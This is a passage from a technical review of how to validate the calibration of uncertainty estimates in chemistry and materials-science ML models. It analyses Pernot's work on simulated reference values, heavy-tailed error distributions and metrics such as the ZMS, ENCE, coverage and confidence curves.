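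In another experiment, the method with the higher correlation failed the check. The task was to predict the energy needed to remove an electron from a metal complex. One method had a correlation of 0.41, compared with a simulated value of 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and it greatly overestimated its high uncertainties. A second method had a correlation of 0.22, which was within one standard deviation of its simulated value, 0.27 ± 0.06.

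Rasmussen and colleagues concluded that simulated reference values were "necessary for these metrics to bear any meaning". They still preferred to plot the root mean squared error against the stated uncertainty in bins, because they could draw most of their conclusions directly from those plots. Simulation also can't fix a basic weakness of the rank correlation. If a model doubles all its uncertainties, the simulated errors double too, but the ranks don't change. The observed and simulated correlations therefore stay the same, and comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. A confidence curve in the original units does reveal it, because the reference curve doubles while the observed curve stays the same.

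### How large a gap is too large?

Even a calibrated model rarely matches its reference value exactly. There are two ways to judge whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

Rasmussen and colleagues used the spread of the simulated values, which shows how much the statistic would vary between test sets if the model were calibrated and D were correct. They report a standard deviation of 0.01 for the rank correlations of the random forests. We calculate that it is about 0.014 before rounding, so a gap of 0.08 is between five and six standard deviations, far more than chance would explain.

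This method uses the assumed D twice, to set the reference value and to decide how far a calibrated model's statistic may be from it. It doesn't use the actual errors to estimate how much the statistic varies. If D has lighter tails than the true distribution, the simulated spread can be too small, as it is for the NLL, and the auditor will then reject too many calibrated models.

The alternative is a bootstrap interval around the observed value. The auditor draws N predictions at random from the test set, with replacement, keeping each error paired with its uncertainty, and computes the statistic. The auditor repeats this many times and builds a 95% interval from the results. The model passes if the reference value lies inside this interval.

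Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, uses such intervals because errors and uncertainties are generally not normal. To show how large a gap is, and in which direction, Pernot also defines a standardized score, ζ. Let ϑ be the observed value, ϑ_ref the reference value, and I⁻ and I⁺ the lower and upper limits of the bootstrap interval. Then

ζ = (ϑ − ϑ_ref) / (I⁺ − ϑ) if ϑ ≤ ϑ_ref

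ζ = (ϑ − ϑ_ref) / (ϑ − I⁻) if ϑ > ϑ_ref

The denominator of ζ is the distance from the observed value to the interval's limit on the same side as the reference value. The model passes if ζ is between −1 and 1, which means the reference value lies inside the interval. For the forest with 100 training molecules, we estimate a 95% interval for the rank correlation of about 0.08 to 0.14, so ζ is (0.11 − 0.19)/(0.14 − 0.11), or about −2.7. A ζ of 1 corresponds to the edge of a 95% interval, or about two standard deviations, so this is again a gap of more than five standard deviations.

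Using only one side of the interval matters when the interval is lopsided. Suppose the ZMS is 1.3, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.8. The reference value of 1 lies outside this interval, and ζ is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. Dividing by half the width of the whole interval would give 0.86, and the model would pass.

The bootstrap takes the width of the interval from the data, so it uses the assumed D only for the reference value, which it treats as exact. With 1,000 repetitions, the average of the simulated rank correlations is accurate to about 0.0004, so the random error from the simulation is negligible. But ζ does not include the error from choosing the wrong D, and more repetitions will not reduce that error.

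Resampling also has weaknesses. It can shift the statistic as well as spread it out. The ENCE, for example, tends to rise because resampling adds more chance variation to each bin, so Pernot recommends checking that this shift is negligible. Bootstrap intervals also become unreliable when the tails are very heavy, because a few extreme errors determine the result. If errors are correlated between similar molecules, drawing predictions one at a time makes the interval too narrow. Simulating artificial errors independently makes the simulated spread too small for the same reason.

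Rasmussen and colleagues used normal errors in all their simulations, although they found several cases in which the z-scores were clearly not normal. Pernot later fitted distributions to the z-scores of two of their neural networks. For the network trained on 150,000 molecules, the best fit was a Student distribution with about 20 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal. For the one trained on 10,000 molecules, the best fit had only about 3.7 degrees of freedom.

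## How much does the reference value change with the assumed error distribution?

Those two fits used squared z-scores and ignored any bias in the predictions. In the 2024 study of simulated reference values, Pernot also fitted the z-scores directly and allowed for bias. For the network trained on 10,000 molecules, ν hardly changed (3.9). For the network trained on 150,000, ν dropped from about 20, which implies nearly normal errors, to 3.1, which implies very heavy tails. It dropped because that network's errors are biased, averaging −0.26 times the stated uncertainty.

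An auditor who simulates a reference value has to choose one D. To see how much the choice matters, Pernot simulated the reference values of several statistics for nine published datasets, first with a normal D and then with t_s(6). With t_s(6), the reference value stayed at 1 for the ZMS and fell slightly for the rank correlation, but rose by almost half for the ENCE.

### The nine datasets

All nine datasets contain predictions of physical or chemical properties, with uncertainties that their developers had already tried to calibrate. Six of them come from three types of model, each applied to two collections of materials data, one on diffusion and one on perovskites (a family of crystals). The last column shows the degrees of freedom of the Student distribution that best fits the z-scores.

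| Dataset | Model | Predictions | Fitted ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | random forest | 2,040 | 6.0 |
| Perovskites | random forest | 3,834 | 3.3 |
| Diffusion | linear regression | 2,040 | 20.1 |
| Perovskites | linear regression | 3,836 | 9.1 |
| Diffusion | Gaussian process | 2,040 | 3.9 |
| Perovskites | Gaussian process | 3,818 | 1.4 |
| Atomization energies | neural networks | 13,885 | 4.4 |
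| logP, 10,000 training molecules | neural network | 5,000 | 3.9 |
| logP, 150,000 training molecules | neural network | 5,000 | 3.1 |

Pernot rejects normality for seven or eight of the nine, depending on whether a ν of 9.1 counts as close enough to normal. The two Gaussian processes are a special case because their predictive distributions are normal, so heavy-tailed z-scores mean that those distributions are wrong, even if the standard deviations are right.

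As a check, Pernot generated artificial errors from the stated uncertainties and compared them with a histogram of the actual errors. A Student D with the fitted ν matched the histogram better than a normal D for seven datasets and equally well for the two linear regressions. For the Gaussian process on perovskites, Pernot had to raise ν from 1.4 to 2.1, because a Student distribution with ν of 2 or less has no finite variance and can't be rescaled to variance 1.

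Heavy tails are also common in a larger collection. In *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, Pernot (2024) fitted Student distributions to the z-scores of 33 more materials datasets, all with predictions from random forests. The fits were very good for all but two, with ν ranging from 1 to 1,743. In the companion study on heavy tails, Pernot found that only two of these datasets had squared z-scores about as skewed as normal errors would produce.

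Pernot chose t_s(6) as the alternative because it differs clearly from a normal distribution without producing so many extreme errors that the statistics become unreliable. Six of the nine fitted values of ν are below 6, so the choice isn't extreme for these data.

### Two statistics that barely move

For each dataset and each D, Pernot averaged 10,000 simulations to get the reference value, then calculated ζ using a bootstrap interval. A dataset fails if ζ is below −1 or above 1.

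The simulated reference value of the ZMS was 1.00 every time, as it should be. The choice of D changed ζ by no more than 0.01. Four datasets passed and five failed, whichever D Pernot assumed.

Under normal errors, the reference value of the rank correlation between absolute errors and uncertainties ranged from 0.11 to 0.57 across datasets. Switching to t_s(6) lowered it by only 0.01 or 0.02, because heavy tails rarely change which of two errors is larger. We calculate that if one prediction has twice the uncertainty of another, the less uncertain one has the larger absolute error 29.5% of the time under a normal D and 30.8% under t_s(6).

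Only the two linear regressions passed the correlation check under either assumption, and both passed under both. Pernot still concludes that the correlation can't validate calibration when D is unknown, and attributes the matching verdicts to chance. The reference value shifts only slightly, but the bootstrap intervals are also narrow. Switching to t_s(6) changed ζ by between 0.2 and 1.3, where a change of 1 equals the distance from the observed correlation to the limit of its interval. The change exceeded 1 for the random forest on perovskites, with 3,834 predictions, and for the 13,885 atomization energies, where ζ went from −3.86 under normal errors to −2.54 under t_s(6). A model with a smaller gap could easily have failed under one assumption and passed under the other. This is more likely with a larger test set, which narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the shift.

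### The ENCE

The ENCE averages the relative gap between actual and stated error size over bins of predictions with similar uncertainties. Pernot used 20 bins for the verdicts below.

| Dataset | Observed | Reference, normal D | Reference, t_s(6) | ζ, normal D | ζ, t_s(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random forest | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 1.66 | 1.04 |
| Perovskites, random forest | 0.126 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 2.78 | 2.13 |
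| Diffusion, linear regression | 0.097 | 0.058 | 0.083 | 1.70 | 0.59 |
| Perovskites, linear regression | 0.135 | 0.043 | 0.063 | 2.94 | 2.30 |
| Diffusion, Gaussian process | 0.131 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 2.52 | 1.66 |
| Perovskites, Gaussian process | 0.244 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| Atomization energies | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 1.93 | 1.33 |
| logP, 10,000 | 0.108 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 2.28 | 1.72 |
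| logP, 150,000 | 0.120 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 2.21 | 1.74 |

Replacing the normal D with t_s(6) raised the reference value by 43% to 50% and changed one verdict, the one for the linear regression for diffusion. This model has an observed ENCE of 0.097, with a bootstrap interval from 0.074 to 0.101. It fails with the normal reference value of 0.058, which lies outside the interval, but passes with the t_s(6) value of 0.083, which lies inside it.

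This dataset's z-scores are also the closest to normal, so the failing verdict is the more plausible one. With its fitted ν of 20, we estimate a reference value of about 0.063 and a ζ of about 1.5, so the model still fails. It also fails under the method in the next section, which needs no assumed D. An auditor who assumed heavy tails to be cautious would probably have passed a miscalibrated model.

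The random forest for diffusion, whose fitted ν is 6.0, narrowly fails under t_s(6). Its interval starts at 0.084, just above the reference value of 0.082, so slightly heavier tails would let it pass.

The other seven fail under both assumptions by a wider margin. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023) helps explain why. Pernot used normal errors and made the stated uncertainties between 5% and 25% too large. When the overstatement was large and there were few bins, the ENCE was close to the true relative gap and hardly depended on the number of bins. When the uncertainties were right or nearly right, the ENCE came mostly from chance differences between bins. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) describes the ENCE as measuring bias in the first case and dispersion in the second. The shape of D mainly affects the dispersion,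 so it matters most for models that are close to calibrated.

### Why heavy tails raise the ENCE

The following derivation is our own. Suppose an auditor divides M predictions from a calibrated model into N equal bins, each with n = M/N predictions and nearly constant uncertainty u. Since each error is u × ε, the root mean squared error in a bin, divided by u, is

√(mean of ε² in the bin)

The mean of ε² has an expected value of 1. Its variance is (κ − 1)/n, where κ is the kurtosis of D, the expected fourth power of ε. For small x, √(1 + x) is about 1 + x/2, so the relative gap between the actual and stated error size has a standard deviation of about

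½ √((κ − 1)/n)

If this gap is roughly normal, its average absolute size is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The ENCE averages these absolute gaps over the bins, which gives

ENCE ≈ ½ √(2/π) × √(κ − 1) × √(N/M)

For normal errors, κ is 3 and the formula becomes 0.56 × √(N/M). Pernot found the same slope of 0.56 by simulation, using 2,000 to 16,000 predictions, 10 to 50 bins and six uncertainty distributions of different shapes. The shape had little effect.

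For t_s(6), κ is 6 and our formula gives a slope of 0.89. Pernot's simulations instead gave

ENCE ≈ 0.004 + 0.779 × √(N/M)

The two results differ because the gaps in the bins are far from normally distributed under heavy tails. We calculate that errors beyond four stated uncertainties contribute 43% of the kurtosis of t_s(6), although only about one case in 370 has such an error. About three quarters of bins with 100 cases therefore contain none, and their root mean squared error is usually a little below u. A few bins contain one or more, and their root mean squared error is far above u. For such a skewed distribution, the average absolute gap is smaller than √(2/π) times the standard deviation. The formula becomes accurate only when most bins contain several extreme errors.

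| Cases per bin | ENCE, normal D | ENCE, t_s(6): formula | ENCE, t_s(6): Pernot's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.114 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.089 | 0.082 |
| 400 | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.043 |

All these values are for a model with perfect uncertainties. With 100 cases per bin, a calibrated model has an ENCE of almost exactly 0.08 under t_s(6). Under a normal D, we calculate that a model would score 0.08 if its errors were about 7% larger or smaller than stated in every bin. For a given D, the reference value depends only on the number of cases per bin, so it is the same for 2,000 predictions in 20 bins as for 5,000 in 50. Halving it takes about four times as many cases per bin.

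For a calibrated model, a larger test set doesn't resolve the ambiguity about D, because with a fixed number of bins, the difference between the two reference values and the chance variation in the ENCE both shrink in proportion to 1/√M. Using more bins makes the ambiguity worse, because the difference between the reference values grows while the chance variation stays about the same. For a clearly miscalibrated model, more data helps, because both reference values approach zero while the observed ENCE does not.

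Even this rule fails when ν is 4 or less, because κ is then infinite. The ENCE of a calibrated model still approaches zero as the bins grow, but more slowly. For ν = 3, we calculate that halving the ENCE when bins are large takes eight times as many cases per bin, instead of four times as many. Five of the nine datasets have a fitted ν below 4.

For the atomization energies, with 20 bins and a normal D, the formula gives 0.021, but the simulated reference value was 0.026. Pernot attributes this difference to isotonic regression, a recalibration method that gives many predictions exactly the same uncertainty. But the artificial errors are independent, so ties between uncertainties shouldn't affect their average ENCE. We suspect the cause is instead the dataset's few very large uncertainties, which all fall into the last bin and dominate its averages, so that bin behaves as if it held far fewer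 cases. An expected gap of about 0.11 in the last bin alone would explain the difference.

The ZMSE, a variant of the ENCE, supports this explanation. It averages the absolute value of the logarithm of the ZMS over the bins. Because it uses z-scores, large uncertainties can't dominate a bin, and its reference value for the atomization energies isn't unusual. But it is just as sensitive to D as the ENCE. Our derivation gives it twice the ENCE's slope, or 1.13 for normal errors, and Pernot found 1.14. The verdict changed for the same dataset, with a ζ of 1.64 under normal errors and 0.26 under t_s(6).

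Pernot had already seen the growth with √N in real data. For the recalibrated atomization energies, the ENCE rose by 0.0064 for each unit of √N. Our formula gives 0.0048 for normal errors, and Pernot's fit gives 0.0066 for t_s(6). For the random forest on diffusion, the observed slope of 0.013 was close to the value for normal errors, even though the z-scores fit t_s(6). For the random forest on perovskites, the slope was 0.015, above the values for both normal and t_s(6) errors. These models still had some miscalibration, which also affects the slope, so an auditor can't use the slope to identify D.

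The atomization-energy model has a reported ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins, which its developers called low. We calculate that a calibrated model would score about 1.9% with normal errors and 3.0% with t_s(6) errors. The reported figure is above both, but how much of it reflects miscalibration depends on the error distribution D.

### The interval can change the verdict too

A statistic with a fixed reference value can still give different verdicts if the auditor simulates the interval around it. The ZMS of the atomization energies is 0.97, and its reference value is 1 under any D. Pernot compared three 95% intervals:

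| Interval | Range | ζ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, normal D | 0.98 to 1.02 | −1.23 | fail |
| Simulated, t_s(6) | 0.96 to 1.04 | −0.78 | pass |
| Bootstrap | 0.94 to 1.01 | −0.71 | pass |

The model passes if a simulated interval contains the observed 0.97, or if the bootstrap interval contains 1.

Kurtosis explains the widths of the simulated intervals. The ZMS averages M values of ε², each with variance κ − 1, so the interval is about

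1 ± 1.96 × √((κ − 1)/M)

With 13,885 predictions, the calculated interval is 0.976 to 1.024 for a normal D and 0.963 to 1.037 for t_s(6), which agrees with the simulations. The second interval is wider by a factor of √(5/2), or about 1.58, regardless of the test set's size.

We estimate from the width of the bootstrap interval that the observed z-scores have a kurtosis of about 6, close to that of t_s(6). But a Student distribution with the fitted ν of 4.4 has a kurtosis of 18, which would widen the interval to [0.93, 1.07]. A few extreme errors determine the kurtosis, so the interval is too narrow when a dataset happens to contain too few of them.

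Whether the interval is simulated or bootstrapped affects the ENCE more than the rank correlation. For the logP network trained on 10,000 molecules, switching from a normal D to t_s(6) reduced ζ from 5.77 to 2.65 with simulated intervals, but only from 2.28 to 1.72 with the bootstrap. The simulated interval widens as the reference value rises, and both changes make the model look better. Pernot therefore recommends using the bootstrap for the interval and simulation only for the reference value. For the rank correlation, the two types of interval usually give similar results, because ranks don't depend on how extreme the largest errors are.

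But the ENCE doesn't satisfy Pernot's own condition for using the bootstrap, that resampling should shift the statistic only negligibly. In Pernot's results for the nine datasets, the average ENCE of the resampled data was 0.006 to 0.044 higher than the observed ENCE. For the linear regression on diffusion, the shift was 0.024, slightly more than the distance of 0.023 between the observed value and the lower limit of its interval. A shift of this size is expected because resampling roughly doubles the chance variance in each bin. This multiplies the ENCE of a calibrated model by about √2, for example from 0.056 to 0.079 with 100 cases per bin. Pernot's version of the bootstrap is designed to correct for the shift, but when the correction is as large as the distance that determines the verdict, values of ζ such as 0.59 and 1.04 are only rough guides.

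### Why the z-scores can't settle the question

Instead of choosing D in advance, an auditor could fit a distribution to the observed z-scores and simulate from that. Pernot suggests using the z-scores as a proxy for D, and they are clearly a better guide than assuming normality by default. However, they follow D only if the model is calibrated, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

Fitting a Student distribution to the z-scores can mislead an auditor, as the earlier example of hydrocarbons and fluorine compounds shows. The model states an uncertainty of 2 for every molecule, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the hydrocarbons and about 2.6 for the fluorine compounds. If the errors are normal within each group, the pooled z-scores have a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 4.7, the same kurtosis as a Student distribution with ν of about 7.6. The auditor would conclude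 that D has heavy tails, when the actual problem is that the stated uncertainties are wrong for every molecule.

The ENCE wouldn't reveal this fault, because the pooled errors have the right size at the stated uncertainty. The fitted D would make the model look better by raising the reference value. Some of the nine datasets may have the same fault. Their heavy tails could come from a heavy-tailed D, from mistakes in the uncertainties that cancel out on average, or from both. Most of them fail the ENCE check under both assumptions, which suggests that mistakes in the uncertainties cause at least part of the heavy tails.

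The fits are also uncertain. Pernot warns that the values of ν for the 33 additional datasets are only indicative and depend on the fitting method. For one of the nine datasets, allowing for bias changed ν from 20 to 3.1.

### How far the results extend

Pernot's nine datasets all come from chemistry and materials science, and six of them use the same two collections of materials. The ENCE verdict changed for one of the nine, which is weak evidence of how often it would change elsewhere. The kurtosis formula is more general because it depends only on the errors, not on the field they come from.

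The only alternatives the study considered were Student distributions, which are symmetric and never have lighter tails than a normal distribution. Errors can also be skewed or have light tails. If D were uniform, for example, κ would be 1.8, and our formula gives an ENCE slope of 0.36. A model whose ENCE matched the normal reference value would then be more than 50% above the correct reference value, so assuming a normal D can hide miscalibration as well as create false alarms.

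Pernot assumes that D is the same for all predictions but acknowledges that there is no evidence for this. If D varies between bins, the reference value depends on the average of √(κ − 1) over the bins. With normal errors in half of the bins and t_s(6) errors in the other half, we calculate a slope of about 0.73. Simulating from either distribution alone would give the wrong reference value.

Pernot made the code and data for *2024_SimRef* public, but the study seems to have had no published replication or direct objection in 2025 or 2026. Some later work takes account of Pernot's earlier findings. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which analyzes optical measurements of blood flow, notes that the ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins and is sensitive to outliers. It uses 15 bins for every method to keep the comparison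 consistent. Even with the same bins and test set, two calibrated methods can have different ENCEs. A method with t_s(6) errors will have an ENCE almost 50% higher than one with normal errors, even though its uncertainties are just as accurate.

Wibbeke and colleagues come closest to an opposing view, recommending the ENCE as practical and robust. In their main test of whether metrics detect known faults, they drew perfectly calibrated predictions from normal distributions and then distorted them, for example by multiplying every stated uncertainty by 0.9. They counted a fault as detected if the metric's value got worse by at least 3%. In the most realistic scenario, which distorted both the predictions and the uncertainties, the ENCE was among the most reliable metrics across 100 repetitions.

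The test compared the same predictions before and after a change, but an auditor usually has no calibrated version of the model to compare against. Wibbeke and colleagues acknowledge that most of their metrics implicitly assume normal errors, an assumption that may not hold in practice. Their educated guess is that about 100 cases per bin are enough. With that many, a calibrated model has an ENCE of 0.056 under normal errors and 0.082 under t_s(6). The difference is about a quarter of the 11% gap that their 0.9 factor creates.

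## Which checks depend least on the error distribution?

An auditor who can't determine D can still use statistics whose reference value is the same, or nearly the same, for every D. For most of these statistics, D affects how much a calibrated model's score differs from the reference value by chance. The auditor has to estimate that variation from the data, and heavy tails make the estimate unreliable.

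### The mean squared z-score

The ZMS, which tests the overall size of the errors, has a reference value of 1 under any D. The auditor checks whether a bootstrap interval around the observed ZMS contains 1, which requires no assumption about the shape of D.

The interval is the least reliable part of the check because squared z-scores have infinite variance for Student distributions with ν of 4 or less. In the study of heavy tails, Pernot generated 1,000 calibrated datasets of 5,000 predictions for each of several Student distributions and counted how often the interval contained 1, which should happen 95% of the time. The share began to fall when ν dropped below about 6 and reached 65% at ν = 2.1, where about a third of calibrated models would have failed.

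The intervals are too narrow because resampling can only reuse errors that are already in the test set. Under t_s(3), for example, we calculate that errors larger than 20 times the stated uncertainty occur about once in 19,000 cases but contribute 6% of the expected ZMS. About three quarters of test sets with 5,000 predictions contain no such error. Their ZMS averages about 0.94, and the auditor cannot tell from the data what is missing.

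Pernot therefore screens datasets with a measure of skewness that a few outliers can't dominate:

β = (mean − median) / (average absolute distance from the median)

Pernot questions the ZMS when β exceeds 0.8 for the squared errors or squared z-scores. This limit is lenient for z-scores. Squared normal z-scores have a β of 0.64, and we calculate that β is 0.73 for squared draws from t_s(6) and reaches 0.8 only when ν falls just below 4. Datasets with ν between 4 and 6 therefore pass, although the simulated intervals were already starting to fail in that range.

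The ZMS can be 1 over the whole dataset even if the uncertainties are too large for some predictions and too small for others, so the auditor can also compute it in bins, grouped by stated uncertainty or by an input. The reference value is 1 in every bin, unlike that of the ENCE. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) used both groupings for the 13,885 atomization energies. The overall ZMS was 0.96, but it tended to be below 1 for lighter molecules, whose uncertainties were probably too large, and slightly above 1 for the heaviest, whose uncertainties were probably somewhat too small.

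However, the bins need to be large. Pernot found that bootstrap intervals meant to have 95% coverage have at least 90% with 100 cases per bin, but need about 1,000 cases per bin to reach 95% when the z-scores follow a Student distribution. Using 1,000 cases per bin allows 13 bins for the atomization energies and only two for the diffusion datasets.

### The relative calibration error

The relative calibration error (RCE) compares the root mean squared error with the root mean squared uncertainty over the whole dataset:

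RCE = 1 − √(mean of E²) / √(mean of u²)

The reference value of the RCE is 0 for any D, because calibration makes the mean squared error and the mean squared uncertainty equal in expectation. But the RCE does not depend on which error belongs to which uncertainty, and it is sensitive to heavy tails in both the uncertainties and the errors. The ENCE averages the absolute value of the RCE over bins.

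Pernot tested this second weakness with normal errors and squared uncertainties drawn from inverse gamma distributions. The ZMS intervals contained the reference value 95% of the time, however heavy the tail of the uncertainties. The RCE intervals contained it less than 80% of the time in the most extreme case. When the errors were very skewed, the RCE of calibrated datasets was also above 0 on average, which makes a model look too cautious. Comparing the means without taking square roots removed this bias. Pernot considers the RCE questionable when the skewness of the squared uncertainties exceeds 0.6.

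On the nine datasets of the previous section, the RCE and the ZMS gave different verdicts for five. For the linear regression on perovskites, the ZMS was 1.23, which suggests that the uncertainties are too small, while the RCE was 0.055, which suggests that they are slightly too large. The RCE gives most weight to predictions with large uncertainties, whereas the ZMS counts every z-score equally. After Pernot removed the 5% of predictions with the largest uncertainties, the two agreed notably better for three of the five datasets. Pernot concludes that the ZMS is the better test of average calibration, though not a fully reliable one.

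A check can fail badly when the tails are extreme, as one of the 33 materials datasets mentioned earlier shows. This dataset of elastic properties contains 5,905 predictions, five with enormous errors. Its ZMS is about 820, yet it passes the test because those five errors also make the bootstrap interval wide enough to include 1.

### Coverage at 1.96 stated uncertainties

Another option is to calculate the coverage, the percentage of errors smaller in magnitude than 1.96u. The target of 95% is the value for a normal distribution, but Pernot showed that it holds almost as well for Student distributions. With more than about 3 degrees of freedom (ν), the expected coverage stays within half a percentage point of 95%.

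Compared with a normal D, a heavy-tailed one gives higher coverage for narrow intervals and lower coverage for wide ones, so the two coverage curves have to cross somewhere in between. For Student distributions, they happen to cross near 1.96. We calculated the coverage of a calibrated model for five shapes of D:

| Error distribution D | Errors within 1 u | Within 1.96 u | Within 3 u |
|---|---|---|---|
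| Normal | 68.3% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| t_s(4) | 77.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| t_s(3) | 81.8% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Laplace (a sharp peak with exponential tails) | 75.7% | 93.7% | 98.6% |
| Uniform | 57.7% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows show that the result depends on the Student family. A calibrated model with Laplace errors would tend to fail on a test set of 10,000 predictions. Pernot relies on the very good fit of Student distributions to the z-scores of 31 of the 33 datasets.

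The coverage check also has a simpler interval, because the number of errors inside the limits follows a binomial distribution if the cases are independent. The chance variation then depends only on the coverage and the number of cases. An extreme error counts as one miss, however large it is. Pernot accepts a model if the binomial interval overlaps the range from 94.5% to 95.5%, which allows for the small effect of ν.

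The coverage check loses some sensitivity by ignoring the size of the errors. For normal errors, we calculate that it needs about 1.8 times as many cases as the ZMS to detect a small error in the scale of the uncertainties. The two need about the same number under t_s(5), and coverage needs fewer when the tails are heavier than that.

Pernot applied both checks to the 33 datasets and excluded those whose squared z-scores were too skewed. The skewness limit was 0.8 for the ZMS and 0.85 for coverage, which corresponds to ν of about 3.

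| Check | Passes | Fails | Untestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 1.96 u | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| ZMS | 13 | 4 | 16 |

The two checks agreed on 13 of the 17 datasets that both could test. Six more datasets could be tested only on coverage, and five of these passed. In the five datasets that failed the coverage check, coverage was slightly too high but never above 97%, which Pernot suggests might still be acceptable. The developers had already rescaled the uncertainties by minimizing the NLL, which pushes the ZMS toward 1, so we should expect many passes.

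In all 33 datasets, intervals of one stated uncertainty had coverage above Pernot's 67% target. Heavy-tailed errors would produce this excess even if every uncertainty were right, so it isn't evidence of miscalibration.

*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) still compares the share of errors within one, two and three stated uncertainties with the normal values of 68%, 95% and 99.7%, and treats closer values as better. A calibrated model with t_s(4) errors would miss the 68% target by nine percentage points.

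*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026), which covers properties of candidate drugs, multiplies the stated uncertainties by the root mean squared z-score on held-out data, which makes the ZMS exactly 1 on those data. It then sets 90% intervals at ±1.645 adjusted standard deviations. We calculate that these intervals would contain 91.9% of the outcomes under t_s(4) and 93.5% under t_s(3), so correcting the scale doesn't ensure 90% coverage.

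Pernot also computed coverage at 1.96u in bins, dividing each of the 18 datasets that passed into 20 bins by stated uncertainty. Very few bins failed, and the worst dataset had four failed bins. The check doesn't measure how large the remaining 5% of errors are, and their size may matter most to a user who fears rare failures.

### Confidence curves

A confidence curve shows how the typical error falls as the auditor removes the most uncertain predictions. If the curve uses the root mean squared error, its reference hardly depends on the assumed error distribution D.

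For the mean absolute error, the reference is the mean uncertainty of the remaining predictions multiplied by the average absolute value of a draw from D. That average absolute value is 0.798 for normal errors and 0.750 for t_s(6). If a calibrated model has t_s(6) errors and the auditor assumes normal ones, the whole curve lies 6% below its reference, as though every uncertainty were 6% too large.

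*Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022) compared reference curves for 1,000 synthetic predictions under uniform, flat-topped, normal, Laplace and t_s(4) error distributions. The curves based on the root mean squared error all overlapped. Those based on the mean absolute error separated, except that the Laplace and t_s(4) curves coincided. By our calculation, these two coincide because the factor is 0.707 for both.

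Dividing each curve by its starting value makes the absolute-error curves overlap too, since the factor cancels out, but it also removes the scale of the errors and uncertainties. Doubling all of a model's uncertainties would leave both the normalized curve and the normalized reference unchanged, so the comparison can't test calibration.

D still affects the width of the band around the reference curve. We calculate that when 100 predictions are left, the root mean squared error of a calibrated model varies by about 7% for normal errors, 11% for Laplace errors and 4% for uniform ones. Pernot at first considered this effect secondary and suggested a normal D as the default. In the later study of simulated reference values, Pernot recommends bootstrapping the observed curve instead. Of the cases in that study, Pernot considers simulated references to seem well suited only to confidence curves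 based on the root mean squared error.

These curves can reveal faults that binned checks average out. For the Gaussian process on perovskites, the curve dropped abruptly to zero before the end. Pernot traced this to a cluster of predictions with stated uncertainties of about 0.01 and errors of at most 0.00000001. The cluster did not show up in a check of the z-scores in 20 bins or in the original developers' diagram with 15 bins.

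A curve that lies entirely below its reference indicates uncertainties that are too large, but a curve that crosses its reference doesn't show whether the model is calibrated on average. In that case, Pernot recommends a separate test of average calibration. The curve also can't show whether the uncertainties are right for each kind of molecule, because it orders predictions only by u.

### Extrapolating to zero bins

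For a calibrated model, plotting the ENCE against the square root of the number of bins gives a straight line. D affects the line's slope, but the line should pass through the origin for any D with light enough tails. Pernot therefore proposed computing the ENCE for many different numbers of bins, fitting a line to this plot, and testing whether its intercept is zero, which doesn't require knowing the correct slope.

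For the atomization energies, the line's intercept was 0.019. This suggests a remaining calibration error of about 2%, compared with the ENCE of about 5% reported for 15 bins. The intercepts for the random forests were 0.06 for diffusion and 0.071 for perovskites. All three intercepts were significantly above zero.

Pernot later applied the method to all nine datasets with the ZMSE, the variant of the ENCE based on z-scores. The number of bins ranged from 10 to 150, with at least 20 predictions in each. All nine datasets failed, including the linear regression on diffusion, which had passed with a reference value simulated from t_s(6).

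Some of these failures may not show miscalibration. In Pernot's simulations with t_s(6), the line for a calibrated model had a positive intercept, 0.004 for the ENCE and 0.006 for the ZMSE, so the right target is slightly above zero.

Heavier tails cause a larger problem. For ν = 3, the ENCE of a calibrated model grows with the cube root of the number of bins once the bins are large. Plotted against the square root of the number of bins, the ENCE follows a flattening curve, and a straight line fitted to it has a positive intercept. We estimate this intercept at roughly 30% of the ENCE in the middle of the plot. Five of the nine datasets have a fitted ν below 4, so their failures are weaker evidence of miscalibration. The linear regression on diffusion has nearly normal z-scores, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

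The points on the plot are also all calculated from the same errors, while an ordinary confidence interval for the intercept treats them as independent. For 13,885 predictions with normal errors, we calculate that the ENCE varies by about 0.004 between test sets, whatever the number of bins. Much of this variation shifts neighboring points in the same direction, so the uncertainty of 0.003 that Pernot gives for the intercept for the atomization energies is probably too small. The intercept of 0.019 is still far from zero compared with a variation of 0.004.

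### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids assuming a D by taking the width of the intervals from past errors. The usual procedure, called split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside n cases that the model did not train on.
2. Compute a score for each, such as the absolute error divided by u.
3. Sort the scores. For 90% intervals, take the score with rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
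4. For a new case, state the interval from the prediction minus qu to the prediction plus qu.

With 99 cases, q is the 90th smallest score. When the new case's score is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% probability of falling at or below q, for any continuous distribution of the errors. The same argument explains why a perfect ensemble has a flat rank histogram.

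The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* that this is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. But it fails if the new cases differ systematically from the old ones, for example because a laboratory has moved to a new class of molecules.

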